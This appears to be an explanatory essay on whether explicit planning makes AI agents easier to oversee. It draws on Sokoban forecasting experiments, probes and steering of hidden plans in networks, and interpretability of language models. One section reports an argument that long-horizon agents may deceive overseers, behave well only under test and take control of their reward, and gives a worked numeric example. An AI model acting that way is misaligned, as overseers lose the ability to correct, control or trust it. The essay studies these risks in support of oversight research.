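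This uncertainty may disappear in a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play. In other cases, it mainly affects observers who can't see the plan. A novice who reads the master's notes can forecast a move they couldn't have found themselves, and anyone with a copy of Deep Blue can run it to see what it would play. The argument also applies to any skilled agent, including one that reacts without planning. So overseers have reason to ask for the plan, but this argument doesn't give them reason to avoid planners.

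Even with the plan in view, an overseer may be able to forecast an action but not judge it, just as the novice may read that the master intends to sacrifice a queen and have no idea whether that is wise. The confident forecast of the result also covers only what the agent is trying to achieve. A passenger can be sure that a taxi will reach the airport without knowing whether it will run a red light.

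### A planner's world model may leave out what people need to see

A planner can have an excellent world model for its own purposes that tells people very little. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why. Many planners judge an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of the state it leads to:

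$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

Here *A* is the action that a policy picks in state *s*, *r* is the reward, *S′* is the next state, *v* gives the value of a state, and γ is the discount factor. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if this calculation gives the same result under both models for every policy and function in those sets, in every state, even if the models differ in every other way.

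Suppose that, for the delivery robot, crossing the lawn and crossing the flower bed both earn no immediate reward and lead to states worth 10. With γ at 0.9, each choice scores 9. A model that predicts a lawn in both cases also gives each choice a score of 9, so the robot plans equally well with it. But if the robot chose the flower bed, the model's rollout would show a lawn while the robot drove over the flowers.

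Designers can rule out that model by adding a value function that takes flowers into account. If the flower bed is worth 4 under the new function, an accurate model gives 3.6 for crossing it, while the lawn-only model still gives 9. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions never enlarges the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, 4 independent policies and 100 independent value functions would be enough. Grimm and colleagues see the looser requirement as an advantage because a simpler model saves memory and computing time, but it is a problem for an overseer because the agent's model may leave out things that people care about.

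MuZero's training comes close to this principle, as *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows by analysing a variant of it, but MuZero doesn't fully meet even this standard. For *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards the models predicted with the real ones. The predictions were accurate for a step or two but got worse over longer sequences, even when the agent was following its usual policy. They were worse still for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

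The network's first guesses steer MuZero's search towards familiar moves, where the model is more accurate. When He and colleagues removed that guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in two of the three environments. An overseer should therefore trust the model's predictions less for options the agent rejected than for the one it chose. For example, if a self-driving car rarely brakes in some situation, its world model may be a poor guide to what would have happened had it braked.

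Designers can meet much of this objection by training the model to reconstruct what the agent sees. Chung and colleagues did so in Sokoban, and *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that a similar addition made MuZero's model more faithful and left the agent's performance roughly unchanged. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into images, and trained it together with MuZero on five games. The agents with decoders were slightly stronger at Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. On Atari, they scored higher at Ms. Pacman and slightly lower at Breakout and Pong.

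The pictures were good for board games and much less reliable for Atari. They were worst for small moving objects, which on a street would include children and cyclists. The decoder couldn't show the ball in Breakout even when MuZero was given the current screen, and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry. Accuracy on Atari dropped further in rollouts longer than the five steps MuZero had trained on.

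Even the readable search trees contained impossible positions. In Gomoku, MuZero's search placed stones on occupied squares and continued after a player had won. This did little harm to its play, because its estimates of who had won stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. But an overseer could easily mistake an impossible sequence of moves for a real plan. The decoded images of impossible positions were blurry, so blur might indicate that the search has gone beyond the positions the model learned to represent.

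Reconstruction therefore addresses the objection well in visually simple worlds but only partly in others. It also conflicts with LeCun's advice to discard unpredictable detail, so people who want planners for safety have to choose between planners that reconstruct what they observe and planners that discard such detail.

### Planning far ahead may lead to harmful strategies

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*), worry about what reinforcement-learning agents will do if they plan over long periods more effectively than people. Such an agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. If people may withhold the reward, the agent can collect more by stopping them, and it is more likely to succeed if they don't expect it. It therefore has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, even though nobody gave it a hostile goal.

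How far ahead an agent plans can affect whether it takes control of its reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 point a day, people will cut off the reward after day 100 unless the agent takes control of it, and taking control would make the agent lose 30 days of points. An agent that looks 50 days ahead expects 50 points if it behaves and 20 if it takes control, so it behaves. An agent that looks 1,000 days ahead expects 100 points if it behaves and 970 if it doesn't, so it takes control.

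Cohen and colleagues argue that tests are unlikely to reveal these tendencies once an agent is capable enough. Good behaviour proves little if the agent had no real chance to take control during the test, and a test that does give it that chance is dangerous. They propose that governments ban sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

The two cases against preferring planners conflict over simulation. Forecasting any agent by simulating it depends on the agent behaving normally in the simulation, and a capable long-term planner has the strongest reason not to. If Cohen and colleagues are right, simulation will be least reliable for the most dangerous agents.

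However, their argument doesn't favour agents with hidden plans, because the incentive comes from the goal and the horizon, and an agent that plans in its activations has it too. If two agents have the same goal and horizon, overseers have a better chance of catching the one whose plan they can read. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the article, also helped write the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, which relies on world models that are open to inspection.

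The argument does give regulators a reason to be careful about how they encourage open planning. If developers comply by replacing simple reactive agents with powerful long-term planners, overseers will be able to read the agents' plans, but the agents will be more dangerous. Limiting how far ahead agents plan would help. A car, for example, only needs to plan a few seconds ahead to give a person time to brake.

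*Position* (2025) instead proposes regulating agents based on the sequences of actions they take autonomously, so regulators wouldn't have to decide whether an agent plans. Bengio and colleagues have since proposed a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probabilities of answers to questions and have no long-term plans. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* objects that a powerful system like this would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something like persistent goals could emerge from errors in its world model.

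### Where the positions part

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts that experiments can test:

- **Does the plan predict the action?** If an overseer can forecast a reactive agent just as well by simulating it, there is much less reason to demand a planner.
- **Can people read hidden plans?** Reliable probes would let overseers check implicit planners without asking developers to change them. The probes would have to work on networks much larger than the DRC, and on facts that the agent had little reason to represent.
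- **Do stated plans bind the agent?** MuZero's search determines its next move. A language-model agent's written plan may not, and a driving model's stated reason may not determine its path.
- **Do people benefit from seeing a plan?** A plan might help a passenger predict the car, or just make them trust it more.
- **What does open planning cost?** Adding a decoder to MuZero cost little in most of the games that Guei and colleagues tried. Giving up a strong end-to-end driving model for one that has to search through readable rollouts could cost a lot more.

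## How well a plan predicts the next moves of a game-playing agent

Only Chung and colleagues have directly compared how well an overseer can forecast agents that plan explicitly, plan implicitly or don't plan. They also tested forecasting by running a copy of the agent in a simulator. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison or extended it to another environment, so the details of their experiment matter a lot.

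### The experiment

Chung and colleagues trained MuZero, Thinker, DRC and IMPALA agents on Sokoban for 25 million steps, with three separately trained agents of each type. They then stopped the training and recorded the agents' play. Each record held the board, the move the agent had just chosen, its inner state at that moment and the moves that followed. They used these records to train a separate neural network, the predictor, to forecast the agents' moves, and tested it on levels it hadn't seen.

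The predictors learned from 1,000 to 50,000 recorded steps, at most 0.2% of what each agent had trained on. This seems realistic, because an outside inspector will usually have seen far less of an agent's behaviour than its developer has.

The predictor had to forecast the agent's next five moves, and it got credit only if all five were right. This standard makes more sense in Sokoban than in driving, because a forecast with four correct moves could miss the one push that makes a level unsolvable. It may seem harsh for driving, where a passenger wouldn't care if the car changed lanes one second later than forecast.

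The event to forecast was whether the agent would stand on a randomly marked blue square within five steps. Since this happens at only a minority of steps, a predictor could score well on plain accuracy by always answering no. Chung and colleagues therefore used the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real events that the predictor catches. Suppose the event follows 100 of 1,000 recorded steps, and the predictor raises 80 alarms, of which 60 are right. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 score is about 0.67. A predictor that always answers "no" has an F1 score of 0. The F1 score gives precision and recall equal weight, but many overseers wouldn't, because missing a car that is about to run a red light, for example, is usually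 much worse than stopping one that wasn't going to.

Every predictor received the current board and the move the agent had just chosen. The researchers also trained baseline predictors that received nothing else, to measure how much the agent's inner state improves prediction. They needed this baseline because many moves in Sokoban are obvious from the board. For example, an agent pushing a box down a corridor with a target at the end will probably keep pushing.

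| Agent | Inner state the predictor received | Effect on five-move forecasts | Effect on event forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The rollout its search visited most | Accuracy rose from 40% to 87% | Large gain |
| Thinker | All its rollouts | Large gain | Large gain |
| DRC | Its hidden states | Moderate gain | No gain |
| IMPALA | Its last convolutional layer | Moderate gain | No gain |

### What the plans added

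The predictor's failure rate fell from 60% to 13% when it was given MuZero's plan, which was a single line of play from a search of 100 simulations.

Thinker's predictor had a different problem, because it received both the rollout the agent would follow and the ones it had rejected. The predictor could probably learn to tell them apart, since the agent chooses its real moves using its rollouts' predicted returns and how often it has visited each option, as Chung and colleagues found in their earlier work on Thinker. Rollouts are also usually limited to five steps, which cover the move the agent is about to make and the next four, so the predictor would have to infer the fifth forecast move without a rollout step to draw on.

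A rollout is already a list of moves, which is what the predictor had to produce. The DRC's hidden states, in the version Bush studied, are 6,144 numbers, and a predictor has to learn from examples what they mean. The comparison is fair from an overseer's point of view, because the overseer has to do the same decoding. But it doesn't show that the DRC's next five moves are less settled than MuZero's, since they may only be harder to extract.

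It's less clear how much the activations of the other two agents, the DRC and IMPALA, helped. The paper describes the gain for moves as moderate for both, but in a slide summary, Chung and colleagues call it moderate for the DRC and minimal for IMPALA, "consistent with the degree of planning in each type". If IMPALA's activations help about as much as the DRC's, some of the DRC's gain probably has nothing to do with planning. Any network that plays Sokoban well has to work out things like which boxes the player can reach, and a predictor with few examples would benefit from getting that information from the activations.

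The event results have a simpler explanation. Chung and colleagues think the DRC and IMPALA probably ignored the blue square because it never affected their reward, whereas the explicit planners' world model kept track of it. This makes the event a good test for side effects that an agent's reward leaves out, but a poor guide to events that the agent has learned to take into account. If a self-driving car is penalised in training for running red lights, for example, its activations will probably contain information about the lights.

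The failure to predict the event for the DRC is still a little surprising, because Bush and colleagues could decode from its activations whether the agent would ever step on a given square again. Two differences may explain this. First, Chung's predictor had to forecast whether the agent would step on the square within five moves, rather than at any later point in the level, and the DRC's plan doesn't seem to include timing. Second, Bush's probes learned from nearly 7 million labels, one for each of the 64 squares on about 107,000 recorded boards. Chung's predictor had only one yes-or-no label per step, from at most 50,000 steps, and also had to find the blue square. So its failure doesn't show that the information was missing.

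### Running the other agents in a world model

When the predictor received rollouts of the DRC and IMPALA simulated in an accurate world model, it forecast those agents even better than it forecast the explicit planners from their plans. This is the most difficult result for anyone who wants to require open planning, because the most predictable agents in the study were ones whose plans nobody had read, including one that may not plan at all.

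This result makes sense because Sokoban's rules involve no chance and the agents in the study were greedy, meaning that they always took the action they rated highest. If the world model is also correct, the simulated agent sees the same boards as the real one and makes the same moves, so the predictor mostly has to copy one simulated run. MuZero's plan, by contrast, can change with the next search.

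Chung and colleagues compare reading an agent's inner state to observing an animal's neural activity, and simulating the agent to watching the animal in a simulated copy of its world. They conjectured that reading the inner state would usually predict better unless the copy was very close to the real world. In Sokoban, the copy was close enough that reading the inner state had no advantage.

The comparison is imperfect because it sets plans from one pair of agents against simulations of another pair. If MuZero is harder to forecast than IMPALA, some of the gap comes from the agents rather than the methods. The fairest test would compare MuZero's plan with a simulation of MuZero, but that would take much more computing time.

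### When the world model is wrong

Sokoban is easier to model than most environments, so Chung and colleagues repeated the tests under three harder conditions. They used a much smaller world model, randomly cancelled some of the agent's moves, and made the player's position uncertain. Forecasts of moves generally got worse with both methods, but the plan-based ones worsened less. Neither method was consistently more robust at forecasting the event.

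They attribute the advantage in predicting moves to how the agents were trained. MuZero and Thinker trained with the imperfect world model, so they learned to cope with its mistakes. The DRC and IMPALA were trained without it and first encountered it when the forecaster ran them in it. If the model wrongly places a box one square to the left, for example, the simulated IMPALA agent will walk around to push the box from that position, and the rest of the forecast will be useless.

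Another reason is probably that the agent picks its move using the same predictions as its plan, even when its world model is wrong. If MuZero's model wrongly shows a clear path to the left, its plan will go left, and so will the agent. The plan therefore still forecasts the next move correctly. But events depend on what really happens, so a plan can correctly give "left, left, up" and be wrong about whether those moves end on the blue square. This might be why the event results were mixed.

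In a random environment, a plan can mispredict an agent's moves even when the agent keeps to its intended route. Thinker's world model and the original MuZero's are both deterministic, so they predict a single result for each move. If the plan is "up, up, left" and the first move has no effect, the agent will need to go up twice more before it turns left, so the forecast is wrong at the third move. Chung and colleagues noted in the Thinker work that a deterministic model might not suit a random environment.

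These tests used one trained agent of each type instead of three, so small differences between the methods could be due to the particular agents. The mixed event results are especially hard to interpret.

Recent evidence from robotics isn't encouraging about how often a real simulator will be good enough. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same robot policies in seven learned world models and in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or a real humanoid robot. Earlier work had mostly compared how often a policy succeeded in each. Zhang and colleagues also compared how it failed, at what stage, and how small changes to the scene affected its success.

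One study of seven world models divided policy failures into planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution failures, such as dropping the right one. Suppose a policy fails at planning in 10% of attempts and at execution in 40%, but the world model predicts 40% and 10%. The model gets the overall failure rate of 50% right but is off by 30 percentage points on each kind. Across 20 simulated two-armed tasks, this error averaged 15.9 points for the best world model and 33.5 for the worst. All seven, including the one that best tracked the policies' success rates, were also poor at showing which policies tended to fail at which stage.

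The results for changed scenes are worse for an overseer. The researchers looked for pairs of similar scenes where a policy succeeded much less often in one than in the other, for instance because a basket had moved. In 95.2% of the tests on the two-armed tasks, the world models understated the difference in success. An overseer most needs a warning when a policy that usually works is about to stop working, but these models tended to show it still working.

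The robot study measured failure rates over many attempts rather than forecasting individual moves, so its numbers can't be compared with Chung's. It also tested learned world models that generate video, and a hand-built simulator may do better. Still, the study suggests that Sokoban is an unusually favourable case for simulation. Where an overseer can't build a good simulator, Chung's results give some reason to prefer an agent with a readable plan, at least for forecasting its moves. That reason is weaker for forecasting events, which most safety rules are about.

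### From five moves to twenty

Five moves is a short horizon, and forecasts get worse quickly as the horizon grows. As an illustration, suppose the predictor has the same chance *p* of being right at every move and its errors are independent. The chance of getting *L* moves in a row right is then

$$P(L) = p^L$$

If each move is forecast independently and with equal accuracy, forecasting all five moves correctly 87% of the time with the plan implies an accuracy of about 97.3% per move. The baseline of 40% without the plan implies about 83.3% per move. At these rates, the chance of forecasting twenty moves correctly would be about 57% with the plan and 2.6% without it. That chance would stay above 50% for 24 moves with the plan and for three without it.

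The real figures for longer horizons could be quite different because the errors aren't independent. An exact sequence fails at the first mistake, so the formula works if the risk of a first mistake is the same at every move. That is unlikely with MuZero because it searches again before each move. By the time it makes the fifth forecast move, it has searched five more times since the recorded plan. Each search starts from an actual board position that the earlier search had only predicted, and may find a better move.

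The later moves in the plan are also based on less evidence. Suppose the search sends 60% of its visits to the leading move at each position. Of 100 simulations, 60 go to the first move in the line, 36 to the second and 22 to the third. The sixth, the last one forecast, gets about five. A new search from that position, with the full 100 simulations, could easily choose another move. The risk of a mistake is therefore probably higher for later moves, which would make the 57% figure too optimistic.

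Differences between boards have the opposite effect. Some boards have only one sensible route, and every new search will find it again. A forecast that has been right for five moves is more likely to be about one of these boards, so it's also more likely to be right about the sixth.

This second effect appears in the closest later measurement, which used a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes and trained a small network to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. They had the network predict all ten moves at once because, if it predicted them one by one, it might build a plausible path from its own earlier predictions instead of from the model's activations.

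Predictions from activations recorded before the model had written out its reasoning got the first move right 41.5% of the time. They got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, about six times the 1.2% expected if errors were independent. When the first five were right, the sixth was also right about two-thirds of the time. The tendency for correct predictions to occur together is clear enough, although the test set had only 300 paths and these longer sequences come from a couple of dozen cases at most.

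Activations taken after the reasoning predicted the next move better (66.49%) than those taken before it, but were worse from the fifth move on. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations away from the wider layout and towards the immediate choice. An overseer who reads the activations just before the model acts might therefore forecast its next move more accurately but its later moves less accurately.

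The two studies differ too much to compare the 7.3% with MuZero's 87%. Arghal and colleagues didn't test an explicit planner, used grids as large as 15 by 15, and compared their results with random guessing instead of a predictor that saw only the maze. Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain some information about the path, but we don't know how much they add to what anyone could guess from the maze.

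For many purposes an overseer doesn't need a twenty-move forecast, because they can read each new plan as MuZero makes it. The twenty-move figure matters to someone who approves a plan once and then stops watching. But if 13% of forecasts are wrong, an overseer who reads every plan will get about 13 wrong forecasts in a 100-move level, although many of them will overlap and concern the same change of plan.

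Designers could also make an agent stick to its plan for longer. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes agents for Sokoban, mazes and other tasks that propose several actions in a row, with a predicted image after each one. The agent can compare different imagined futures first, but once it has selected a plan, it carries out exactly those actions before it looks at the world again. Anyone with the plan knows those moves for certain but can't be sure of their effects, because the agent can't react if a prediction turns out to be wrong. For a self-driving car, that risk would outweigh the gain in predictability if the car committed to a plan for more than a fraction of a second.

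### How far the result reaches

Sokoban is a small single-player game with a fully visible board. A self-driving car shares the road with drivers whose plans nobody can observe, and a correct forecast of the car's next five actions would depend on what those drivers do.

Even among games, the number of decisions in a five-step plan varies. In the Atari game Q*bert, the Thinker researchers point out, the player chooses a new box to jump to only once every five or more actions, so a five-step plan contains about one real decision. When Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the original MuZero on Atari, it searched only at every fourth step and repeated the chosen action in between. A forecaster who knew this could get three-quarters of the steps right just by predicting a repeat of the previous action. In Sokoban every move is a new choice, so 87% accuracy there is more impressive than it would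 be in many other games.

Greedy policies also make forecasting easier. If MuZero instead sampled its moves in proportion to their visit counts, as the original does, and the most-visited move got 70 of 100 visits each turn, the agent would choose the most-visited move five turns in a row only 17% of the time. Reading the plan more skilfully would not remove this uncertainty. A single simulation would no longer show for certain what the agent would do either, but an overseer could run many simulations and report the probabilities.

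The agents also stopped learning before the predictors started. Companies update their systems often, and each update could make a predictor out of date. A predictor that uses rollouts might still work fairly well, because a move to the left means the same thing after retraining. A predictor that uses activations would probably need new records, since retraining can change what each number represents. Simulation needs only a copy of the new policy, as long as the world model is still accurate in the situations that policy encounters.

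The largest limitation is that Chung and colleagues used a modified MuZero as the planner. They gave it Thinker's world model, which predicts the visible board, and changed that model's training so it would keep irrelevant details such as the blue square.

In Thinker, the world model's training normally penalises a *feature loss*. If *ŝ* is the predicted board, *s* is the real one and *g* is the part of the network that picks out features useful for choosing moves, the two penalties are

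$$\text{feature loss} = \lVert g(\hat{s}) - g(s) \rVert^2 \qquad \text{L2 loss} = \lVert \hat{s} - s \rVert^2$$

The feature loss compares only what *g* picks out, so if *g* ignores the blue square, a predicted board without the square gets no penalty. The L2 loss compares the images pixel by pixel, so a missing square always counts as an error. Chung and colleagues added the L2 loss for the forecasting study, so the planners' good results on the event depended on a choice made for the overseer's benefit.

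The standard MuZero might still do well on forecasts of moves, because the moves in its rollouts are readable whatever its hidden states contain. Sokoban's rules are simple enough that a predictor could also work out the agent's future positions from those moves. In other games it would need the predicted states, and adding an L2 loss might not be enough to make them useful. The Thinker paper reports that the choice between the two penalties made little difference to performance in Sokoban, and suggests this is because every pixel there matters about equally. It doubts that the same would hold in Breakout, where the ball covers only a few pixels. A model can leave the ball out with very little increase in L2 loss, even though the game depends on where it goes.

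## Whether plans hidden in a network can be read

The DRC's activations helped Chung's predictors only moderately, but those predictors were given no guidance on what information to extract. Bush and colleagues got much further by starting with a guess about what a Sokoban plan would contain. Their work is the clearest evidence that people can read a plan from a network that keeps no record of one, though they had to know a lot about the game before they could start.

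### Finding the plan in the DRC

A move in Sokoban changes only the squares around the player, so Bush and colleagues guessed that the DRC plans square by square. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the side from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible answers (up, down, left, right or never). To find the correct answers, the researchers let the agent play 3,000 levels and then labelled every board using the moves that followed.

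The probes decoded both facts. For box pushes, a probe on the DRC's second layer had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. An equivalent probe on the raw board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. The agent's own route was harder to decode, with scores of about 0.82. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the probe's input improved its scores only a little, which suggests that the DRC stores each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

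An auditor might want to know whether the agent will enter a forbidden square. When a third-layer probe predicted that the agent would never enter a square again, it was right 98.3% of the time. So if it marks 50 squares as ones the agent will avoid, the agent will enter about one of them on average. This is probably accurate enough to detect a route heading into a forbidden area, which would cross several squares, but not to guarantee that the agent will avoid a particular square. But the decoded map covers the rest of the level, which can last more than a hundred moves, while Thinker's rollouts usually stop after five.

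Next, the researchers watched the plan form. Arrows appeared at the boxes and at the targets, and the two sets grew towards each other until they met, often for several boxes at once. In some levels the DRC first planned an obvious route, then switched to a longer one when it turned out to be blocked. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-game, the arrows moved to a new route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the DRC sometimes kept its longer plan. In those cases, a forecaster who assumed that the agent always takes the best route would be wrong, but could presumably avoid the mistake by reading the arrows.

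Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 more passes through its layers. As it used those passes, the plans decoded by the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately. An overseer who reads the plan too early may therefore see an unfinished plan. Making the agent wait before its first move should improve both its play and the forecast, at least in a game where waiting does little harm, but a car approaching a junction can't always wait.

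### Changing the plan to see whether the agent follows

A probe can find information that the network never uses. For instance, a network might represent its likely route as a by-product of estimating its future reward, while something else picks the moves. So Bush and colleagues altered the plan and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

Each possible answer has its own list of 32 weights in the probe, $w_k$. The probe multiplies these by the 32 activations at a square, *g*, and adds up the results to get a score for that answer. Adding the weights to the activations raises the score:

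$$g' = g + w_k \quad \Rightarrow \quad w_k \cdot g' = w_k \cdot g + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

The probe's output then necessarily shifts toward the new answer, but the agent's behavior isn't obvious in advance, because the change might not affect the rest of the network.

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels for the agent's route and 200 for a box's route, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs of each kind. For comparison, they also tried adding random vectors of similar size.

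| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent usually followed the altered plan, although the result for boxes in the first layer was much less impressive than the others. The random vectors' success rates for the agent's route also varied widely, and some worked quite well by chance.

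Results from another set of levels make it less likely that the researchers were simply directing the agent move by move, a possible objection because they repeated part of the intervention at every step. In each level, one box sits beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The DRC failed all 200 of these levels when it had to move immediately, but solved most of them with extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues could replace the thinking time by adding a single arrow to the plan, showing the agent walking into the corridor. The agent then often pushed the first box out of the way, although nobody had altered the plan for that box, so it seems to have been working out the consequences of its plan. The arrow worked well in the second layer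 and less well in the third, so correcting a hidden plan also requires finding the right place to change it.

### Where the agent will go, and when

Bush and colleagues used the weaker probes, which predicted the action a given number of steps ahead, to test whether the DRC instead stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up. These probes read a layer's whole memory and had 64 times as many weights as the square-by-square ones, yet they did much worse. The researchers concluded that the DRC doesn't plan this way.

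The DRC's plan shows where the agent will go much more clearly than when. Suppose the agent plans to push one box left and another up. The plan's arrows show both routes but not which box the agent will move first, so an overseer would have trouble forecasting the next five moves in order.

The failure of these probes also shows that not finding a plan is weak evidence that an agent has none. An auditor would naturally look for a list of future moves, since that's how MuZero and Thinker record their plans. An auditor who looked only for that in the DRC would have found very little and might have concluded that it doesn't plan.

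The DRC's plan does contain some timing. Taufeeque and colleagues examined all 96 channels in the memory of another DRC, where a channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. They found that many channels store part of the plan directly. One channel, for example, is active wherever the agent will push a box to the right. Some of these *path channels* predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others predict later moves. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the first box has passed. Separate channels hold the very next move. An overseer who knows which channels to read can therefore distinguish "soon" from "later", but does not get anything close to an ordered list of moves.

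The researchers also worked out much of how the network builds the plan. It starts by activating squares next to the boxes and targets. Small grids of weights, called kernels, then extend each path one square at a time. The kernels for going straight have larger weights than the ones for turning, so paths tend to turn only when they can't continue straight. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. Both routes stayed active when the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression.

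Wiping the stored values from the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Path channels were also better than probes for controlling the agent. In a test of whether an intervention could change the agent's next move, channels for the agent's own movement succeeded 53.2% of the time, and probes for the same thing 20.7%. For box movements, the rates were closer, at 86.3% for channels and 82.5% for probes. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. Forecasts based on such probes may still work under familiar conditions, but the correlation could break in an unusual level, where an overseer most needs a warning.

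Even this detailed account only partly reveals the agent's reasons. The DRC prefers short routes, but the path channels contain no penalty for length. The agent usually picks a short route because that route's two ends meet first. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes, which an auditor who knew only that it "prefers short routes" wouldn't have predicted.

### Hidden plans in a more open world

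Sokoban suits square-by-square probes unusually well because the board is a grid and the DRC's memory has the same layout. Bush and colleagues point out that many other networks probably don't store information by location. They found evidence of planning in DRCs of other sizes and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but they left open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

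In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied a more open case, in which a recurrent-network agent trained without a world model must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Its environment, ForageWorld, is a 96-by-96 grid, and the agent sees only a 9-by-11 window around itself. In each new arena, it first explores in widening loops and then returns fairly directly to food patches it has already found. When choosing between patches, it tends to favour those where it has met fewer predators, seen more cows and eaten less often.

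The researchers trained a linear decoder to predict the agent's future position from its activations. The decoder did better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead, but only for positions measured from the agent's starting point. It couldn't predict positions measured relative to the agent's own body, so an auditor who tested only for those would again have found nothing.

This is weaker evidence of planning than the DRC results. An agent's present position already partly predicts where it will be in 50 steps, since it can only walk so far, and an agent at the edge of the map is likely to come back towards the middle. A decoder could therefore partly predict the agent's future position even if the network never computed a route. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the behaviour as "planning-like", which seems about right. Changing the decoded position to see whether the agent heads for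 a different patch would be a much stronger test.

Their most useful result for overseers is that the agent's position was readable only because the designers had trained the network to keep track of it. The agent had an extra task of outputting its own position at every step. When the researchers removed this task, they could no longer decode the position better than chance, and the agent did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. Chung and colleagues similarly had to train their world model to keep track of the blue square. Developers who don't want to build explicit planners could still train an agent this way to make it easier to read, but they would have to decide before training what overseers will want to know.

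### Reading plans in language models

A language model's memory has no grid that matches the world, and its tasks have no fixed set of squares and directions. Arghal and colleagues chose a simple task, having GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes. Even there, a linear probe like the ones that worked on the DRC recovered only 39.1% of the cells in an 11-by-11 maze. A small neural network recovered 75.7%. The network put the agent and the goal in roughly the right places but often missed walls.

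The decoded mazes helped explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded one, which suggests that the model often made a sensible move based on an incorrect representation of the maze. Overall, though, an overseer would have predicted the model's next move slightly more often by working out the shortest path through the real maze than by decoding the model's activations first.

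Decoding a whole plan was harder. Using activations from before the model's reasoning, the best decoder recovered the first five moves 7.3% of the time, the first six 5.0%, and the first seven 3.8%. Activations from after the reasoning gave better results only for sequences of up to four moves. Arghal and colleagues tried decoders of three sizes to check whether the decoder was solving the maze itself. The largest did no better overall than the middle one, so the information probably came from the model.

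They had less success with causal tests. They replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of move only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where their probes read the plan had no effect, whereas Bush and colleagues could change the DRC's route by altering one layer. The probes find information about the coming moves in the language model, but nobody has shown that the model uses that information to choose them.

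Better causal evidence comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, writes rhyming lines. Before it starts a line, the model identifies words that could rhyme at the end, and these candidates then shape the whole line. If the previous line ended in "night", for example, the model might already have identified "light" as a candidate and choose words that lead up to it. Language models produce one word or part of a word at a time, so one might reasonably have expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

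A plan for a rhyme has one goal, only a few words away, and it's easy to guess what to look for because the poem's form requires a rhyme. An agent that edits software for several hours could have many goals that its overseer hasn't thought of. The tracing was also slow. Anthropic said at the time that people needed a few hours to understand what the method found, even for prompts of only tens of words. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues have since proposed much simpler tests for this kind of planning and tried them on rhymes and question answering. Simpler tests should make it practical to check more models, but someone still has to choose the future word to test for.

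### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't require guessing in advance what an activation represents. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One copy writes a description of an activation in ordinary language, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Both receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer. Leaving out something important should make reconstruction harder, so the descriptions tend to become more informative during training.

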